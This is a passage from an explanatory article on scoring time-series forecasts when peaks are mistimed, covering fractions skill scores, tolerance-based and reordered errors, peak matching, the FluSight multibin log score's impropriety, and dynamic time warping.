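With ten-hour windows, random guessing scores 0.69 and would easily be mistaken for a useful forecast. Late beats random guessing in all windows longer than one hour.

The last row behaves like an ordinary skill score. It is negative while the forecast without peaks is better, and crosses zero when the window is twice as long as the delay, just as Late overtook Low under WAPE. Two versions of the score share the same name, so a published value is hard to interpret unless the reference forecast is also given.

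### Three fast streams in the solar wind

In *Spatial-temporal fractions verification for high-resolution ensemble forecasts*, Duc, Saito and Seko had already extended the windows from space to time, using periods of one, three and five hours for rainfall in Japan. Owens applied the idea to a single time series, the speed of the solar wind near the Earth from mid-October to mid-November 2006. Fast streams arrived on 20 and 28 October and 9 November.

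His forecast came from a model of the Sun's outer atmosphere and contained all three streams at about the right speed. For comparison he used a constant 432 kilometres per second, the average for the month:

| | Forecast | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 114.0 km/s | 98.9 km/s |
| MAE | 84.6 km/s | 85.0 km/s |
| Correlation with the actuals | 0.28 | 0 |

The constant is clearly better than the forecast by RMSE and practically equal to it by MAE. A forecast that varies as much as the observations needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat a constant on squared error, and this one's was only 0.28. The problem was timing, since the forecast streams arrived 0.71 to 2.17 days before the observed streams they were matched with, or 1.56 days on average. Their top speeds were off by only 40 kilometres per second on average.

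Owens then counted the hours above 500 kilometres per second. The actuals had 192 and the forecast had 177, but only 68 hours were in both. The forecast missed 124 fast hours and predicted 109 false ones, for a total of 233 errors. The constant never exceeds 500, so its only errors were the 192 fast hours it missed.

His version of the fractions skill score uses the constant as the reference:

$$\text{FSS}(k)=1-\frac{\text{average of }(o_j-p_j)^2\text{ for the forecast}}{\text{average of }(o_j-p_j)^2\text{ for the constant}}$$

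He moved the window boundaries through all starting points and averaged the scores. In one-hour windows, every fraction is 0 or 1 and the score is $1-233/192=-0.21$. The score crosses zero at a window length of about 20 hours and is about 0.2 at 45 hours. It approaches 1 when the windows are nearly as long as the month, because 177 hours is close to 192. At that length, the order of the fast hours doesn't affect the score.

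The window length at which the score crosses zero depends on how long the peaks last as well as on how badly they are timed, so it does not measure the timing error. Owens describes the 20 hours as roughly comparable to the average timing error, but that error is 1.56 days, or 37 hours. For short peaks, the score would cross zero at twice that, about 75 hours. It crosses much earlier here because the streams are long. The 192 fast hours amount to 64 per stream, so a stream forecast 37 hours early still overlaps the real one. If three identical streams each lasted 64 hours and were forecast 37 hours early, the score would be −0.16 in one-hour windows and would cross zero in windows of a little over 30 hours.

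The example is unfair in two ways, one favouring the forecast and the other the constant. Owens adjusted the forecast afterwards, sampling the model 5 degrees away from the usual position because this improved the stream of 28 October. A real forecaster could not have done that. The constant is the average of the month being forecast, which nobody knew in advance. This helps it under RMSE and MAE but does not affect the fractions skill score, since any constant below 500 would have produced the same fractions. Owens calls the constant a poor benchmark and would prefer a forecast that repeats the solar wind of 27 days earlier, about one rotation of the Sun. With three streams in one month, the example shows how the score works but gives little evidence of how good such forecasts usually are.

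In a second example, he took the north-south component of the magnetic field in the solar wind during a solar storm in July 2000, smoothed it and delayed it by 18 hours. The field swings between north and south during such a storm, so a delayed copy can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. The copy had a correlation of −0.1 with the original, and it scored worse than a constant near zero on the pointwise measures. Its fractions skill score was negative for windows shorter than 10 hours but positive for windows of about 10 to 30 hours. MAPE would have been useless here even without the delay, because the field repeatedly passes through zero.

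### Windows still favour smooth forecasts

A forecaster can still improve a fractions skill score by being too cautious. Antonio analysed how the score changes when the forecast fractions vary more or less than they should but keep the same average and the same correlation with the actual fractions. With a fixed reference like the one Owens used, the score is highest when the standard deviation of the forecast fractions, divided by that of the actual fractions, equals the correlation. This is the same rule as for ordinary squared error, applied to windows instead of hours.

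The version by Roberts and Lean is less vulnerable. At a correlation of 0.5, muting the fractions raises the score by at most about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 with a fixed reference. But a forecaster can often raise the score by predicting too many events, because a larger forecast total increases the denominator, and this can outweigh the additional error.

Antonio's remedy is to define events by rank instead of by a fixed value. For the solar wind, one could compare the fastest 10 percent of hours in the forecast with the fastest 10 percent in the actuals. Both series then have the same number of events, so no one can gain by predicting more. But the score no longer measures whether the speeds are right, because halving all of a forecast's swings would leave its ranks and its score unchanged.

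### Comparing a forecast with the underlying mean

For goods that sell rarely and at random, no forecaster can predict the day of the next order. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, therefore propose replacing each actual with the mean of the process behind it. If $\mu_t$ is that mean, the error becomes

$$e^{\text{m}}_t=\mu_t-f_t,$$

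and any of the usual measures can be computed from it. A part that sells one unit with a probability of 20 percent has a mean of 0.2 in every period, whether or not a sale takes place, so a forecast of 0.2 has no error. The mean-based MAPE divides by $\mu_t$ and is defined unless the mean itself is zero. In simulations the mean is known. For real data, Prestwich and colleagues suggest the average of the whole series or, if demand changes over time, a moving average that reaches both forwards and backwards.

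They tested the idea on 100,000 periods of simulated demand of this kind. Exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past values, with more weight on recent ones. Croston's method, a standard for intermittent demand, smooths the size of the orders and the time between them separately. The third forecast was always zero:

| | Smoothing | Croston | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.201 |
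| Mean squared error | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.202 |
| Mean-based MAE | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.201 |

The zero forecast has the lowest MAE because the median demand is zero, but it ranks last under the mean-based MAE. Squared error already ranks the methods in the same order as the mean-based measure. If each period's demand is independent of the past, the expected squared error is the variance of demand, 0.16 here, plus the squared distance between forecast and mean. Comparing forecasts with the mean instead of actual demand removes the 0.16, which makes the differences between methods easier to see but doesn't change their ranking.

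Squared error and the mean-based MAE rank forecasts differently when demand comes in streaks. In another simulation by Prestwich and colleagues, demand switched between 0 and 1 with a probability of 30 percent. Smoothing had the lowest squared error, 0.245 against 0.264 for Croston's method, but Croston's method had the lower mean-based MAE, 0.094 against 0.137. The researchers saw this as a fault of squared error because they had assumed that a suitable measure must rank Croston's method first, smoothing second and the zero forecast last. They acknowledge that other researchers may reject this assumption.

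There is good reason to reject it here. The chance of a sale is 70 percent after a period with a sale and 30 percent after one without. Smoothing makes some use of this pattern, but the mean-based measure counts every departure from the overall mean of 0.5 as an error. A forecast that predicted each sale perfectly would have a mean-based MAE of 0.5, the same as always forecasting zero.

In the running example, where the mean is 19, the Mean forecast also has a mean-based MAE of zero, while Late and a perfect forecast both score 16.2. Mean-based measures are therefore suitable only if the timing of demand is unpredictable and the user needs the average rate. Group totals avoid this problem because they average the forecast as well as the actuals, so a perfect forecast still scores zero.

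## Allowing a tolerance in time

Averaging over groups removes the double penalty by ignoring the order of the hours in each group. A score with a *tolerance* in time keeps the individual hours but can match a forecast value to an actual value a few steps away. With a tolerance of one hour, Late's peak at hour 5 counts as a forecast of the real peak at hour 4, even if averaging would have put those hours in different groups.

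Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics*, which documents a platform for evaluating solar forecasts, describes a tolerance in value rather than time, called a *deadband*. If an error lies within a chosen percentage of the observed value, the platform sets it to zero. This allows for inaccurate measurements but doesn't help with timing. In the running example, a deadband of 90 percent would erase every error of Low and Mean, since none exceeds 90 percent of the actual value. It would also erase Late's error at the missed peak but not at the false peak, where the error is 900 percent of the actual value, so Late would be the only forecast with any error.

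### Reordering the forecast

Haben and colleagues build the tolerance into an ordinary pointwise error. Before scoring, they reorder the forecast values to fit the actuals as closely as possible, but no value may move more than $w$ steps. The *adjusted error* is the error that remains:

$$E_w=\min_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-f_{\pi(t)}|^p\right)^{1/p},\qquad |\pi(t)-t|\le w$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is the original hour of the forecast value that ends up at hour $t$, and each value appears exactly once. The power $p$ determines how heavily large errors count. For $p=1$ the result is $n$ times the MAE, and for $p=2$ it is $\sqrt{n}$ times the RMSE. With $w=0$ no values move, so the adjusted error equals the ordinary one.

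With a tolerance of one hour, Late's values at hours 4 and 5 can be swapped, and its MAE falls from 18 to 0. Low and Mean stay at 9 and 16.2 because each forecasts the same value for every hour, so reordering changes nothing. If Late's peak were two hours late, a one-hour tolerance wouldn't lower its MAE, because the error is the same with the peak at hour 5 as at hour 6.

Finding the best order is an *assignment problem*, like giving $n$ jobs to $n$ workers at the lowest total cost. The tester makes a table with a row for each forecast value and a column for each time point, and enters the error $|y_t-f_i|^p$ that would result from putting that value at that time. If the move would exceed $w$ steps, the tester enters a huge number instead to rule it out. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, then picks one entry from each row and column with the smallest possible total. The computing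 time grows roughly with the cube of the number of time points, which is manageable for a day of 48 half-hours. Haben and colleagues score each day separately, so a peak forecast for just before midnight that arrives just after it still incurs the double penalty.

Reordering can correct a forecast with one early peak and one late peak, which shifting the whole forecast can't do. Unlike dynamic time warping, it can also change the order of events, which Haben and colleagues consider necessary for households with irregular habits. But it can't split or merge values. A forecast of 55 at both hour 4 and hour 5 has the right total, but its two errors of 45 give it the same MAE as Low at any tolerance.

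If the tolerance is as long as the series, the best order simply pairs the highest forecast with the highest actual, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. Timing then no longer counts. Haben and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the *mean displacement* too, which is the average number of steps that the values moved. For Late it is 0.2 hours, because two of the ten values moved by one hour. Over 24 hours the same delay would give only 0.08. For real households they use a weighted version in which the peaks dominate:

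$$\hat D=\frac{\sum_i f_i^4\,d_i}{\sum_i f_i^4},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance that value $f_i$ moved. For Late this is almost exactly one hour, its timing error. Several orders can have the same error, especially where a series is flat, so it makes sense to choose the one with the least movement.

To demonstrate the measure, Haben and colleagues scored four forecasts of an artificial series of 20 time points with a single peak. They set $p=4$ so that missed peaks would count far more than small errors:

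| Adjusted error | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at the right time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Peak slightly late | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Flat, at the average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Peak at a very different time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth power already reduces the double penalty, because making two equal errors instead of one raises the result by a factor of only $2^{1/4}$, or 1.19, compared with 2 under the MAE. Without a tolerance, the late peak still has a larger error than the flat forecast. With one step of tolerance its error is slightly smaller than the flat forecast's, and with three steps it equals that of the peak at the right time. The two peaks then differ only in mean displacement, which is 0.6 steps for the late peak and 0 for the on-time one.

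### The test on 600 households

Haben and colleagues then scored forecasts for 600 British homes, each with ten weeks of half-hourly readings. They forecast the final week one day at a time with three methods, including the flat forecast and a "last week" forecast, which repeated the readings from the same weekday a week earlier.

The third method, averaged adjustment, starts with the median use at each half-hour on past days of the same weekday. It then takes the previous weeks one at a time, reorders each to fit the profile so far, and averages it in. A peak whose timing changes from week to week can therefore remain a peak instead of being flattened by the averaging.

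With a tolerance of three half-hours, the two spiky forecasts compared with the flat one as follows:

| Number of homes where the method beat the flat forecast | Without adjustment | Only after adjustment | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged adjustment | 360 | 208 | 32 |
| Last week | 105 | 270 | 225 |

The averaged-adjustment forecast was no better than a flat line for 240 homes when scored by the ordinary error. When scored by the adjusted error, which allows a tolerance in time, it beat the flat line in all but 32 of those homes. Haben and colleagues warn that a tester without the adjusted error might mistakenly reject the other 208 forecasts.

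But the adjustment can only change the comparison in one direction. It never raises an error and it leaves the flat forecast as it was, so a forecast with peaks can only gain on a flat one, even if its peaks come at random. Suppose the ten hours of the running example repeat, and a forecaster puts a full-sized peak at a random hour in each ten. With a tolerance of $w$ hours, the guess is close enough at $2w+1$ of the ten possible hours. The average adjusted MAE is then:

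| Tolerance | 0 | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at a random hour | 16.2 | 12.6 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Low | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The guess contains no information about timing, yet it beats Mean with one hour of tolerance and Low with three hours. With the fourth power and one hour of tolerance, the guess also beats Mean, with an average error of 75 compared with 81.

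A tolerance of three half-hours is less generous than this, because a day has 48 half-hours. If a home had one short peak a day, a random guess would fall within three half-hours of it only 15 percent of the time. But if it had five short peaks at random times, a guess would fall that close to at least one of them 55 percent of the time. The household study has no control of this kind for the 600 homes. The "last week" forecasts partly make up for that, since 225 of them still failed to beat the flat line after adjustment, so the tolerance evidently doesn't make every spiky forecast beat it.

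For the three homes introduced earlier, Haben and colleagues did check the displacements against chance. If a value is equally likely to move to any place within the limit, it moves on average by

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{2w+1}$$

steps, which is 1.7 half-hours for $w=3$ (ignoring the ends of the day). In household A, whose peaks arrive on schedule, the forecast values moved much less than that, even when the limit allowed large moves. In households B and C, the displacements closely matched random assignment for every limit below ten half-hours. Haben and colleagues conclude that in household C the error probably fell because the adjustment matched irregular behaviour by chance. Yet household C's forecast is one of those that beat the flat line only after adjustment. An unknown share of the 208 may be like it.

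The flat forecast was also a weaker baseline than it could have been. It was the average of past use, which is the best flat line for squared error. With the fourth power, the best flat line is higher because large misses count for much more. In the running example, a flat line at 39 has an error of 67, compared with 81 for Mean. The spiky forecast might have lost to such a line in some of the homes where it won.

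Haben and colleagues also assumed the ranking of the three methods. They chose them to form a clear hierarchy, with the flat forecast at the bottom and averaged adjustment at the top, and they treat the fact that the adjusted error reproduces this order as a point in its favour. They did not test whether a battery would have done better with the higher-ranked forecasts. The results show no sign that the score unfairly favours averaged adjustment, even though both use the same reordering. The "last week" forecast beat averaged adjustment in 30 homes on the unadjusted error and in 46 on the adjusted error. Copying last week keeps every spike at full size, so there is more double penalty to remove.

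### Choosing the tolerance

The right tolerance depends on what the user can do with a mistimed peak. Haben and colleagues would choose the tolerance that lets a battery reduce peak demand the most. They add that a late forecast should arguably be penalized more than an early one, because the battery has to be full before the peak arrives. The tester can easily build this into the table of costs, for example by letting a forecast peak be up to three steps early but only one step late.

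*Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting in the Context of Energy Management Optimization* tested how much the choice of limit matters. It used the adjusted error in a forecasting method that looks for similar past days, so the limit determined which days counted as similar. The forecasts then controlled an energy management system in a simulation of 100 homes. When the goal was to lower the peak load, the best limit reduced it by over 22.5 percent on average, compared with a method that used the ordinary pointwise distance. When the goal was lower costs or greater self-sufficiency, no limit brought a significant improvement. The 22.5 percent figure is for the best of several limits, so a user who has to choose one in advance may gain less.

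Whatever the forecast is used for, the tolerance should be well below half the usual distance between peaks, or almost any forecast peak will be close enough to a real one to count as a match. It should also be shorter than the forecast horizon. A one-hour tolerance, for example, would not penalize a one-hour-ahead persistence forecast, which copies every peak an hour late.

### Matching peaks one to one

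The adjusted error still averages over all hours, including those in which nothing happens. If only the peaks matter, the tester can compare them directly:

1. Choose a definition of a peak and apply it to both series.
2. List every forecast peak and real peak that lie within the tolerance of each other.
3. Match them one to one, making as many pairs as possible. If several matchings have equally many pairs, take the one with the smallest total timing error.
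4. Count each pair as a hit, each remaining real peak as a miss and each remaining forecast peak as a false alarm.

A practical way to define a peak is to set a threshold, say 50 in the running example, and treat each unbroken run of hours above it as one peak, timed at its highest hour. The alternative of counting every value higher than both its neighbours would include each small wiggle in a noisy series and leave out any peak with a flat top. With any threshold, though, a small change in a forecast value, such as from 49 to 51, can turn no peak into one that counts in full.

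Without one-to-one matching, a forecaster could put peaks at hours 3, 4 and 5, counted here as separate peaks, and claim three hits for one real peak. One-to-one matching gives this forecast one hit and two false alarms. Greedy matching can also lose hits. Suppose the real peaks are at hours 4 and 6, the forecast peaks are at hours 5 and 7, and the tolerance is one hour. Pairing the forecast peak at hour 5 with the real peak at hour 6 leaves no real peak within reach of the forecast peak at hour 7. Pairing 5 with 4 and 7 with 6 produces two hits. The assignment method from the previous section finds this second pairing automatically.

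Two ratios summarize the counts:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}$$

Recall is the share of real peaks that the forecast caught, and precision is the share of forecast peaks that occurred. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean. The Solar Forecast Arbiter reports recall as the probability of detection, and also reports the false alarm ratio, which is 1 minus precision.

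Recall is worthless by itself. With a tolerance of one hour, a forecast with a peak every third hour catches every real peak, provided that the real peaks are at least three hours apart. In general, it takes one forecast peak every $2w+1$ steps. If the running example repeats, so that a real peak comes every ten hours, the scores are:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average timing error of the hits |
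|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 h |
| Peak every third hour | 100% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.67 h |
| One random peak in each ten hours | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.67 h |
| Low or Mean | 0% | undefined | 0 | none |

The trick lowers precision, but its average timing error still looks good. A hit can never be further off than the tolerance, so the average is always small and means little unless recall and precision are also high. The F1 score can also mislead. The forecast with a peak every third hour has a higher F1 than one with a random peak in each ten hours, although neither contains any information about timing. If real peaks came every five hours, the first forecast's F1 would be 0.75. As with grouped scores, the tester has to score an uninformed forecast in the same way to know what counts as a good result.

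The counts also don't measure how far a peak rises above the threshold. The tester can easily add this by comparing the heights of the two peaks in each matched pair.

### Scoring the daily peak

If each day has exactly one peak by definition, there is no need to work out which forecast peak corresponds to which actual peak. The BigDEAL Challenge, an electricity forecasting competition that drew 78 teams in late 2022, defined peaks this way. Teams forecast the load in each hour, the highest load of each day and the hour in which it would occur. In *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, Rubattu, Maroni and Corani (2023) describe how the competition was scored and the methods they used to come third in the qualifying match and sixth in the final.

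In the qualifying match, the timing score was the average error in hours, so a forecast of 8 p.m. for a peak at 6 p.m. cost 2. The final used a steeper scale:

| Timing error | 0 | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 5 h or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the qualifying match | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | equal to the hours |
| Cost in the final | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Both scales penalize even a one-hour error, so neither has a tolerance in the strict sense. But the final's scale gives a one-hour error only a small penalty, and it gives all errors of five hours or more the same penalty.

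The change of scale also changes the best forecast. Suppose the peak is equally likely to come at 8 a.m. or 6 p.m. In the qualifying match, every hour from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. had the same expected penalty of 5, so a team did no worse by forecasting 1 p.m., when no peak was expected. In the final, a forecast of 1 p.m. would certainly receive a penalty of 10, while a forecast of 8 a.m. or 6 p.m. would receive 5 on average. The final's scale therefore favors forecasting an hour when the peak may occur.

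The final had two more scores. Magnitude is the MAPE of the daily peak values, which is reasonable here because daily peaks are never close to zero. Shape divides each day's forecast by its own highest value, does the same with the actuals, and adds up the absolute differences over the five hours around the real peak. Treating the running example as one day gives:

| | Late | Low | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
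| Magnitude | 0% | 90% | 81% |
| Timing (final) | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Shape | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Late scores best on all three measures. Shape still compares the curves hour by hour, so Late incurs the double penalty, 0.9 for each of its two errors. The flat forecasts do worse because dividing a flat line by its own maximum gives 1 in every hour, as if the peak lasted all day. A flat forecast also has no peak hour, so a team that submitted one would have to pick an hour arbitrarily.

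### Recall and precision without a tolerance

A score can count hits and false alarms without allowing any timing error. Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast the load on 200 low-voltage feeders, the cables that connect small groups of homes and businesses to the grid. Their score is modeled on a fuse, which melts if the current stays too high for too long. They average the load over a moving window of one hour and mark every quarter-hour at which the average exceeds 40 percent of the feeder's highest load. They mark the forecast the same way, then compare the two sets of marks one quarter-hour at a time.

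The moving average reduces the double penalty only a little. Suppose the load is zero except for a rectangular peak of one hour, and the forecast has the same peak an hour late. After averaging, each peak is above the threshold for five quarter-hours, and the two overlap in one of them, so recall and precision are both 20 percent. With a delay of half an hour, they would both be 60 percent. Peak matching with a tolerance of one hour would give 100 percent in both cases.

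Kaas and colleagues compared nine models over a horizon of four days. The best F1 score for high consumption came from the foundation model Chronos-2. The last row of this table is a simple reference that follows from the share of quarter-hours above the threshold, about 16 percent:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, point forecast | 72% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Chronos-2, 95 percent quantile | 98% | 38% | 0.55 |
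| Average of the same weekday in the last four weeks | 66% | 72% | 0.69 |
| High load predicted all the time | 100% | 16% | 0.27 |

The 95 percent quantile lies above the point forecast, so it crosses the threshold much more often. A grid operator who relied on it would miss almost no overloads but intervene needlessly in most cases. Kaas and colleagues see measuring this trade-off as the main use of the score. They point out that a common alternative, computing the error only at the real peaks, would not penalize false alarms.

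Chronos-2's lead over a four-week average is modest, and part of it comes from weather data that would not be available four days ahead. Without weather and calendar data, its F1 falls to 0.72. Feeders are above the threshold for almost four hours a day on average, so the score mostly measures whether a model recognizes long periods of high load. It gives little indication of how well the models time short peaks. To allow for small delays, one could treat each unbroken run above the threshold as a single event and match the events one to one.

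### The dispute over flu forecasts

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a tolerance in time for several years in FluSight, its annual flu forecasting challenge. Instead of naming a single week, teams gave a probability for each week in which the flu season might begin or reach its peak. The usual *logarithmic score* for such forecasts is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the week that turned out to be right. It is 0 if the forecaster was certain of that week and negative otherwise. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* sets out a more lenient version, which adds the probabilities of the neighbouring weeks first:

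$$S=\ln(p_{i-1}+p_i+p_{i+1})$$

If a team gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to weeks 44, 45 and 46, and the season began in week 45, its score was $\ln(0.2+0.3+0.1)=\ln 0.6=-0.51$. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) reports that CDC already scored the 2015–16 season this way. The version used in later seasons, known as the multibin log score, also allowed a tolerance in value. For forecasts of the share of doctor's visits due to flu-like illness, it counted the probabilities within half a percentage point of the observed share.

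This score can reward forecasters for reporting more certainty than they have. Suppose a forecaster believes that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If they report these probabilities, they score 0 if the peak comes in week 4 but $\ln 0.7=-0.36$ if it comes in week 3 or 5, for an average of −0.21. If they instead claim to be certain of week 4, they score 0, the maximum, in all three cases.

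A score is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best result when they report what they believe. The ordinary log score is proper and the multibin version is not. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight*, competitions, shows why. If $\tilde p_y$ is the average of the probabilities from $d$ weeks before week $y$ to $d$ weeks after it, then

$$\ln\sum_{i=-d}^{d}p_{y+i}=\ln\tilde p_y+\ln(2d+1).$$

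The last term is the same for every forecast. The multibin score is thus the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast. To do well, a forecaster should submit something sharper than their belief, so that the blurring turns it back into what they believe. Bracher works out the best submissions for several beliefs about weeks 2 to 6, with a tolerance of one week:

| Belief | Best submission | Expected score if honest | Expected score of best submission |
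|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 25, 33, 25, 8% | 0, 25, 50, 25, 0% | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| 17, 17, 33, 17, 17% | 0, 50, 0, 50, 0% | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| 60, 20, 12.5, 5, 2.5% | 0, 91, 0, 9, 0% | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the second row, the best submission rules out week 4, which the forecaster considers most likely. In the third row, it moves nearly all the probability from week 2 to week 3. A health official who took these numbers literally would be badly misled.

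Bracher then applied the strategy to forecasts submitted by a Los Alamos National Laboratory team for the 2016–17 season. The changes used only the submitted probabilities, not the later outcomes. The average score improved for all seven forecast quantities, for example from −0.48 to −0.43 for the peak week and from −0.39 to −0.33 for the start of the season. These results cover one team in one season, and the gains are moderate. For the peak week, the probability counted towards the score rose from about 62 to 65 percent on average.

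Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. The greater danger is that a team tunes its model to the official score on past data and unknowingly produces overconfident forecasts. At least one group avoided this. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) report using the ordinary log score for most of their internal evaluation and for weighting their models, partly because it is proper.

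Reich and colleagues knew that the score was improper and had said so in the comparison of FluSight models that Bracher criticized, but they preferred it because it measured "accuracy of practical significance". Their published reply again focused on how useful different scores are in public health. A forecast that is one week off may indeed serve a hospital as well as a perfect one, but allowing for this doesn't require a score that rewards false certainty. CDC could rank the teams by a proper score and afterwards add up the probabilities for neighbouring weeks for officials who want to know the chance of a peak around a certain date. Bracher similarly suggests using the log score for evaluation and supplementing it with measures that are easier to interpret.

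The problem is less serious for forecasts that name a single week. If the peak has a 35 percent chance of coming in week 3, 25 percent in week 4 and 40 percent in week 5, a tolerance of one week makes week 4 the best answer, although it is the least likely of the three. That answer is sensible if everyone knows that the question is which three-week period will contain the peak, and misleads only readers who take week 4 to be the most likely week.

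CDC dropped the tolerance soon after the exchange. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the challenge switched to the log score of the single correct bin in the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's criticism and the response to it. Bracher and Reich later co-wrote *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021), which compares the log and multibin scores with the weighted interval score. This is a proper score for forecasts given as several ranges, such as one that should contain the outcome half the time and another 95 percent of the time. A forecast scores better when its ranges are narrow and worse when the outcome falls outside them.

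FluSight now uses the weighted interval score for its main forecasts, of weekly hospital admissions. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, apply it to the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25 and a form of the log score to the earlier ones. The weighted interval score again counts each week separately, so a wave forecast a week late can incur the double penalty. Teams can at least express doubt about the timing by widening their ranges, which a point forecast doesn't allow, but they don't always widen them enough. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the 95 percent ranges contained the actual number of admissions least often in the week ending 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked.

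## Aligning the two curves and scoring timing separately

Scores with a tolerance let single values or peaks move in time. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and squeezes the time axes of both curves until they fit as closely as possible. Ehret and Zehe (2011), in *Series distance*, trace its success to speech recognition, where one speaker may draw out a word that another says quickly. In forecasting, DTW removes the double penalty for a late peak, but it can also remove errors that matter.

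### How the warping works

DTW pairs every actual with at least one forecast value, and every forecast value with at least one actual. A value can belong to several pairs, but the pairs must stay in order, so an actual can never be paired with an earlier forecast value than the actual before it. The first values of the two series are always paired, and so are the last. The DTW distance is the smallest total error among all such pairings.

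There are too many pairings to try them all, but a table finds the best one. Let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of pairing the first $i$ actuals with the first $j$ forecast values. Then

$$D(i,j)=|y_i-f_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The first term is the error of the new pair. The second is the smallest total error of any path to the cell above, the cell to the left or the cell diagonally above and to the left. A step down pairs the same forecast value with the next actual value, a step to the right pairs the same actual value with the next forecast value, and a diagonal step moves forward one hour in both series.

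Here is the table for hours 3 to 6 of the running example, with the values themselves in brackets:

| | Late, hour 3 (10) | Late, hour 4 (10) | Late, hour 5 (100) | Late, hour 6 (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual, hour 3 (10)** | **0** | **0** | 90 | 90 |
| **Actual, hour 4 (100)** | 90 | 90 | **0** | 90 |
| **Actual, hour 5 (10)** | 90 | 90 | 90 | **0** |
| **Actual, hour 6 (10)** | 90 | 90 | 180 | **0** |

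The real peak and the forecast peak meet in the second row and third column. Their local distance is 0 and the smallest neighbouring entry is also 0, so the entry is 0. One cell to the right, the local distance is 90 and the smallest neighbouring entry is the 0 just found, so the entry is 90. The final distance, in the bottom right corner, is 0.

Tracing back from that corner, moving each time to the predecessor with the smallest total, gives the pairs. This path, shown in bold, pairs the first actual with two forecast values, the actual peak with the forecast peak, and the last two actuals with the last forecast value.

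Over all ten hours, the DTW cost is 0 for Late, 90 for Low and 162 for Mean. Like shifting and reordering, DTW doesn't reduce the error of the flat forecasts, so their costs are ten times their MAE.

Most users limit the stretching with a band, which excludes cells where $|i-j|$ is more than $w$ steps. With $w=0$ only the diagonal remains, and the total is the ordinary sum of absolute errors. A band of one hour is enough to bring Late's total to 0, but a peak two hours late would still total 180. The band also saves time, because the program fills only about $n(2w+1)$ cells instead of $n^2$.

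### What a cost of zero can hide

Without a band, the timing of the forecast peak hardly matters. In the running example, a full-sized peak at any hour from 2 to 9 has an error of 0 after alignment. The error is 180 at hours 1 and 10, because the alignment must pair the two curves' first values with each other, and likewise their last values. A forecaster who picks one of the ten hours at random therefore has an average error of 36, well below Low's 90.

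A persistence forecast renewed at every step does almost as well on any series. DTW can pair each copied value with its original, so only the first copy and the last actual have any error. The total cost is at most

$$|y_1-y_0|+|y_n-y_{n-1}|,$$

however long or volatile the series is. Hydrologists who used DTW to find years with similar river flow gave a related warning, which Ehret and Zehe quote: the stretching loses the exact time of the flood peak, which is critical in flood prediction.

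DTW can also hide errors in how long a peak lasts. Suppose the actuals are 10, 100, 10, 10 and the forecast is 10, 100, 100, 10:

| | Forecast 10 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual 10** | **0** | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| **Actual 100** | 90 | **0** | **0** | 90 |
| **Actual 10** | 90 | 90 | 90 | **0** |
| **Actual 10** | 90 | 180 | 180 | **0** |

The alignment distance is again 0, because the alignment matches both forecast values of 100 to the single actual peak, even though the forecast total is 220 and the actual total is 130. Over ten hours, a forecast that stays at 100 from hour 4 to hour 9 also has a distance of 0, although it predicts a total of 640 instead of 190.

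The adjusted error still includes this mistake because it uses each forecast value exactly once. With one-to-one pairing, the absolute errors add up to at least the difference between the two totals, so the error here stays at 90 at any tolerance.

Haben and colleagues rejected DTW for household demand partly because it can merge repeated peaks with little or no penalty. If the actuals are 10, 100, 10, 10, 10 and the forecast is 10, 100, 80, 100, 10, the DTW distance is only 20, while the pointwise absolute errors add up to 160. They also considered a variant called Move-Split-Merge, which adds a fixed penalty for each duplication or merge. This discourages stretching, but if the penalty is small, a peak that is an hour late still scores the same as one that lasts an hour too long, because each needs one merge and one duplication.

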